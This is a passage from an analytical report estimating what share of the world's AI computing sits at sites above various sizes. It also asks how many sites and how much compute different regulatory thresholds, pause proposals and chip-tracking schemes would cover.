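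They recommend this procedure because a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. When they drew 100 observations each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can also give the wrong tail index. For 10,000 artificial observations with a true index of 1.5, lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave 0.4 and 0.2. A line fitted to ranks gave 1.49, which is reassuring for the TOP500 estimate because that estimate also relies on ranks.

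There are too few AI sites for the full power-law test. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations to estimate the exponent reliably, and find that about 100 are too few to reject the wrong distribution. The June data have 24 sites above 100,000 H100e. Even several hundred observations may not be enough. For the 580 American cities with more than about 52,000 people, comparing a power law with a lognormal gave p = 0.93, which is almost no evidence for either. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal in only one of their 24 datasets.

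More sites of the same kind would do little to distinguish a power law from a lognormal, because the two differ most among small installations, which are missing from both the satellite survey and the older dataset of Pilz and colleagues. Leaving out small sites can also make a power law look like a lognormal. At size x, a lognormal has a local tail index of (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the sizes, so the index falls toward smaller sizes. The index also falls below 100,000 H100e in the survey, but probably because Epoch AI searched less thoroughly for smaller sites.

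A calculation shows how much the choice matters. For a lognormal, the share of computing above T is:

share above T = Φ((ν − ln T)/σ)

Here ν = μ + σ², and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. Two conditions determine ν and σ. Suppose that 46% of computing is above 100,000, as with the power law, and 13.5% is above 750,000, which is the five largest sites' share of the 36 million. Then ν is 11.31 and σ is 2.01. The two curves give:

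| | Power law, a = 0.8 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 100,000 | 46% | 46% |
| Share above 10,000 | 69% | 85% |
| Share above 1,000 | 84% | 99% |
| Installations below 1,000 | 107,000 | 1,400 |

The curves are constructed to agree at the top, but at 10,000 H100e they are 16 percentage points apart. Clauset and colleagues warn, in the context of predicting rare, huge events such as major earthquakes, that two curves that look the same within the data can lead to very different conclusions outside it. Here the same problem affects estimates for small installations.

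Neither column is believable for the smallest sites. One has only 1,400 AI installations below 1,000 H100e, and the world surely has more, because even a single eight-chip server counts as an installation. The power law has enough small installations but assigns too much compute to them. The truth probably lies between the two columns, so if the share above 100,000 is close to 46%, the share above 10,000 is likely between 69% and 85%.

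### Chips instead of H100e, and clusters instead of sites

A change of unit can be treated as a change of threshold. If every chip counted as 2.5 H100e, like the newest NVIDIA chips, a site of 100,000 chips would have 250,000 H100e. Splitting every site into two equal clusters has a similar effect, because a site then needs 200,000 H100e for its clusters to reach 100,000. The power law with a = 0.8 gives these results:

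| Unit | Above 100,000 | Above 10,000 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e, whole sites | 46% | 69% | 84% |
| Chips, if each counts as 2.5 H100e | 33% | 61% | 79% |
| H100e, each site split into two clusters | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| H100e, each site split into four clusters | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| H100e, equal sites joined in pairs | 54% | 75% | 88% |

The second row exaggerates the effect of counting chips, because many chips are much slower than a B300. Globaia lists 447,000 of Google's older TPUs at Papillion, Nebraska. That is more than Abilene's GPU count, but they amount to only about 101,000 H100e, a tenth of Abilene's capacity. Google's newer site in Arcola, Virginia, has 54,000 chips and slightly more computing capacity than Papillion.

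Such differences affect which sites pass a threshold more than how many do. The September data include 22 sites that will have at most about 144,000 H100e when complete. Seven of these had more than 100,000 H100e, six had more than 100,000 chips, and five had both. Counting chips instead of H100e added Alibaba's Zhangbei site and removed Google's Arcola site and its site in Midlothian, Texas. Among larger sites, it would also remove those with 100,000 to 250,000 H100e of new NVIDIA chips.

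Splitting sites into clusters changes the share of compute above 100,000 H100e the most. Nobody has published how most large campuses divide their chips, so the rows for two and four clusters are only examples. The effect depends on how evenly the owner divides the chips. Splitting Abilene into its eight buildings would leave all of its compute in clusters above 100,000 H100e, but if a site of 150,000 were split evenly in two, both halves would fall below that threshold.

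If owners commonly trained models across several sites, the share of computing in large networked groups of chips could be higher than the share at large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers training runs that combine many distant clusters of 5,000 chips each, and recommends tracking chips rather than data centers partly for this reason.

### Published estimates

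No published source seems to give the share of the world's computing at sites above each of the three sizes. The closest figures cover only the sites in a survey, such as the 15% that Epoch AI gave for its first 13 sites in November 2025, rather than all sites above a given size.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) still use the 15% but combine it with a later world total of 20.2 million. The 2.5 million H100e at those 13 sites would have been 12% of that total. They also describe the 20.2 million as chips, although Epoch AI's figure is in H100e. Neither detail much affects their argument about enforcement, but a reader could easily mistake the 15% for the share of the world's chips in large data centers.

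*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to a claim about the distribution, though it gives no percentages. It says that governments could verifiably bring the majority of AI chips into monitored facilities, that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. If they can find sites that small, "majority" is cautious, because sites above 10,000 H100e have well over half of the compute on any plausible curve.

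### The combined estimate

A power law that flattens below 10,000 H100e fits the evidence better than a single power law or a lognormal. This section uses an index of 0.8 above that size, which matches the largest known sites, and 0.5 below it, which is close to the 0.46 among disclosed Hopper clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs. The 0.46 may be too low because some company clusters are missing from the data, but the curve must flatten somewhat to keep small installations within the limit set by chip sales.

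If the two parts of the curve meet at 10,000, the shares of compute at sites above 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 H100e are 54%, 82% and 95%. The curve implies about 60 sites above 100,000 H100e, 420 above 10,000 and 1,900 above 1,000, plus about 22,000 smaller installations averaging 90 H100e. These numbers are all plausible, but the curve is so flexible that this does not strongly confirm it.

Rounded, and with some weight on the lower share from the single power law, the estimates for late 2026 are:

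| Site size (H100e) | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | 50% | 35–65% |
| Above 10,000 | 80% | 65–90% |
| Above 1,000 | 95% | 85–98% |

Each range is a judgment, meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true value. For the highest threshold, the lower end is below the survey's floor of 40% because the world total could be larger than 36 million. At 30% coverage, known sites above 100,000 would hold only 26% of the total, but there would probably also be more undiscovered large sites. At 79% coverage, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, known sites above 100,000 would alone hold about 70%. If the threshold were 100,000 chips instead of 100,000 H100e, the central estimate would be lower, probably 40–45%.

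The amount of computing at sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e is the least well-supported input. In the central estimates, these sites hold 30% of the total, or about 11 million H100e, but the survey has located at most about 2 million of those. Whether the rest is at sites of this size depends on how Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spread their chips across ordinary data centers. If these companies have fewer such sites than assumed, and more of their chips are at large campuses that the survey missed, the share above 100,000 could be well over half. If they instead keep many chips in groups of a few thousand, the share above 10,000 could fall below 70%.

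## What rules set by cluster size would cover

Laws and proposals that apply only to large AI clusters usually define "large" in operations per second. Estimating how much computing they would cover and how many sites a regulator would have to register requires converting those thresholds to the equivalent number of H100s.

### Converting the lines to H100s

The best-known threshold, 10^20 operations per second, comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter on clusters that could reach that speed and had connections of 300 Gbit/s or faster, and on their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January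 2025.

The number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the number format. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers, so it takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits and 101,000 at 16. If a regulator used the 8-bit speed on NVIDIA's data sheet, which assumes sparsity, 25,300 would be enough. Fewer chips are needed if they are faster. About 20,000 B300s, which need about 40 MW, would reach 10^20 at 8 bits.

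Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in two other proposals but don't give the number formats. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses above 10^17 operations per second and impose a prohibition above 10^19. Both thresholds are ten times higher in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, has a much lower limit. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, comparing chips by their 16-bit speed, would have to be in a monitored facility. So would any group with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Six B300s have the speed of only about 15 H100s, but their 1,728 GB of memory would put them over the limit.

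| Line | Rule or proposal | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | US reporting; Aguirre's prohibition | 50,500 | 101,000 |
| 10^19 | Miotti's prohibition | 5,050 | 10,100 |
| 10^18 | Aguirre's licensing | 505 | 1,010 |
| 10^17 | Miotti's licensing | 51 | 101 |
| 16 H100s | Monitoring under the draft agreement | 16 | 16 |

The rescinded export rule exempted imports of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs per buyer per year. A cluster of that size would fall between the 10^18 and 10^19 lines, but the exemption did not limit cluster size.

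### Compute covered and sites registered

The next table applies the lines, at 8 bits, to two illustrative curves described earlier, the power law with a = 0.8 and the curve that flattens below 10,000 H100e. Both curves count whole sites, although some of the rules apply to clusters.

| Line | Compute covered, a = 0.8 | Sites | Compute covered, flattened curve | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 54% | 93 | 63% | 109 |
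| 10^19 | 75% | 620 | 87% | 700 |
| 10^18 | 88% | 3,900 | 96% | 2,800 |
| 10^17 | 96% | 25,000 | 99% | 9,300 |
| 16 H100s | 99% | 62,000 | 99.8% | 17,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^20 to 16 H100s less than doubles the share of compute covered, but it multiplies the number of sites covered by about 670 on the first curve and 150 on the second, because each lower threshold adds smaller sites. With a = 0.8, the 93 sites above 10^20 average about 210,000 H100e. The sites added by lowering the threshold to 10^18 average 3,100, those added between 10^18 and 10^17 average 140, and those added between 10^17 and 16 H100s average 28.

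The number of sites at the lower size thresholds is very uncertain. At 16 H100s, the two curves give almost the same share of compute, but one gives nearly four times as many sites as the other.

Coverage under the 10^20 line depends considerably on the number format. With a = 0.8, reading the line at 16 bits would reduce coverage to 46% of compute, at about 50 sites, while allowing for sparsity would increase it to 61%, at about 170 sites.

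A fixed line also covers more sites as the industry grows. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in September 2024, the largest known site had about 100,000 H100e. Only a few sites could have been above the line at 8 bits, and possibly none were at 16. If every site now doubled in size, the number above the line at 8 bits would rise from 93 to about 170.

Regulators may also want to lower the threshold over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. At that rate, a threshold of 50,500 H100s would fall to about 620 after four years. If chips were still distributed as they are today, with a = 0.8, coverage would rise from 54% to 87% of compute, and the number of sites covered would rise from 93 to 3,300.

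That argument is weaker if only the most capable models matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better algorithms also benefit the owners of the most computing, so they may stay ahead. In the most favorable case, monitoring the world's 50 largest data centers might be enough. On the a = 0.8 curve, those are the sites above 100,000 H100e, which hold 46% of compute. But the paper says regulators will probably have to monitor much more.

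Baker and colleagues argue for a high threshold. They consider only rules for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, because checking smaller uses would intrude on more people and require more precise methods. They even suggest a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a few chips.

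A more recent US threshold is set in megawatts. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers faster permits to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI, and does not require reports on their chips. After cooling and other overhead, 100 MW supports roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100e of recent NVIDIA chips, so this threshold is between the 8-bit and 16-bit readings of 10^20.

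### Why the draft agreement has a limit of 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to match their limits on training. Their draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored group could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily, but could exceed the higher one only very slowly.

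The limit was also set at 16 H100s because of their cost. That many cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own them, and a few old game consoles would not exceed the limit. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be challenging, though they think the limit might have to fall to 8. They consider 16 plausibly sufficient only if some AI research is also banned.

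They would register the largest clusters first:

| Deadline | Clusters above | Compute covered on the two curves | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100e | 69–82% | 360–420 |
| Day 10 | 1,000 H100e | 84–95% | 1,900–2,300 |
| Day 100 | 100 H100e | 94–99% | 6,600–14,000 |
| Year 2 | 16 H100e | 99% or more | 17,000–62,000 |

Scher and colleagues expect this order to bring most chips under monitoring quickly. They base that on a power law fitted to Pilz and colleagues' old dataset, which is a poor guide to cluster sizes, but the conclusion holds on both curves here. The schedule is harder to reconcile with the draft's text, which gives countries only 120 days to register every group above 16 H100e and move it into declared facilities.

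Moving the chips could be a bigger job than registering them. The plan is to relocate clusters below 1,000 H100e to secure sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. On the two curves, clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100e contain about 2 to 5 million H100e in total, and even the lower figure is more than Colossus 2 has.

### The size at which sites can be identified

Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that authorities can find data centers with 10,000 or more chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They think sites near 10,000 H100e can be found mostly because such a site usually has a large footprint and an electrical substation, and gives off a lot of heat. For smaller sites they rely more on mandatory reports, sales records and inspections.

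Koopmanschap and Barten also find that clusters become much harder to identify below about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW. Above that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100e, it looks much like the equipment on a hospital or hotel.

The evidence for 10 MW as the dividing line is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore doesn't show whether the program would fail at 9 MW or only at 4 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites.

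If a regulator can find only sites above about 10,000 H100e from the outside, it would miss most of the sites covered by the lower thresholds. A threshold of 10^18 would cover 2,800 to 3,900 sites on the two curves, but only 360 to 420 of them are above 10,000 H100e. To find the others, the regulator would need reports from owners or records of chip sales.

### Buterin's proposal for a temporary pause

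In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes preparing for a much larger intervention, which would cut the computing available worldwide by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He would support building this capability only if convinced that making companies liable for harm was not enough, and he was not calling for an immediate pause. According to Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025 in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to halt construction of large AI data centers.

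A 90% cut today would leave about 3.6 million H100e, roughly what makers had sold by the middle of 2024. Suppose governments made the cut by closing the largest site first and working down. The table shows how far they would have to go:

| Curve | Smallest site closed, 90% cut | Sites closed | Smallest site closed, 99% cut | Sites closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 280 H100e | 6,400 | 13 H100e | 73,000 |
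| Flattened below 10,000 | 3,100 H100e | 960 | 66 H100e | 8,100 |
| a = 0.6 | 5,600 H100e | 440 | 63 H100e | 6,800 |

With a = 0.8, a 90% cut would require closing installations as small as about 280 H100s, the size of a university cluster. If the largest sites have more of the total, as on the other two curves, governments could reach 90% by closing only sites with at least several thousand H100e, and would have far fewer to close. A 99% cut would require closing thousands of small installations on any of these curves. Closing only the sites above 10,000 H100e, which are the easiest to identify, would cut compute by about 80% on the central estimate given earlier, still less than Buterin's minimum.

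Buterin's preferred method works through the chips, so it would not need a list of sites. Makers would add a secure component to industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop running unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for all the hardware, so nobody could authorize one machine alone. Buterin sees this as an advantage over legal shutdown orders, because governments might exempt their armed forces from those.

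The component would not affect chips already in use. If the world stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, every new chip has the component, and owners retire no old chips, today's chips will make up 10% of the stock after two and a half years and 1% after five. A 90% cut would therefore not be possible until about two and a half years after makers started adding the component. A 99% cut could come somewhat sooner than five years, because owners might retire many old chips by then.

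Buterin deliberately leaves out consumer hardware, so the percentage depends on what counts as available compute. In the earlier example, 20 million high-end gaming cards had 14% of the combined computing capacity of gaming cards and AI chips, so stopping every AI chip would cut the total by only 86%. However, the gaming cards would be hard to use together.

### Counting sites or tracking chips

The main alternative to a register of sites is to track each chip from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this for international agreements, partly because fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips. Inspecting data centers would often be a waste of time, since more than 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI in 2024. Some data centers also house classified government systems that no country would want foreign inspectors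 to see.

Chip tracking also depends less on where a rule sets its size threshold. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, and several such clusters might train a model together. If the threshold were lowered, a regulator who counts sites would have to look for many more buildings, but one who tracks chips would already have the records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect chip tracking to keep working as the threshold falls. They point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

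The main argument for counting sites concerns chips that makers have already sold. Scher and colleagues reject plans that track only new chips. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even though old chips would soon be a small fraction of the stock. About 36 million H100e are already in operation, and someone would have to locate them. At least with current technology, inspectors also need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing.

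There are also far fewer sites than chips. About a hundred sites have more than half of the world's AI computing on either curve, whereas makers had produced around ten million AI chips by the end of 2024. For rules within one country, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says monitoring data centers may be enough, because companies are less able than governments to evade the rules. For international agreements, it recommends monitoring both data centers and chips, but relying more on the chips.

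Any rule based on cluster size would need to combine data from the two methods. A sales record shows who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is, and owners such as Roche spread their chips over several sites.
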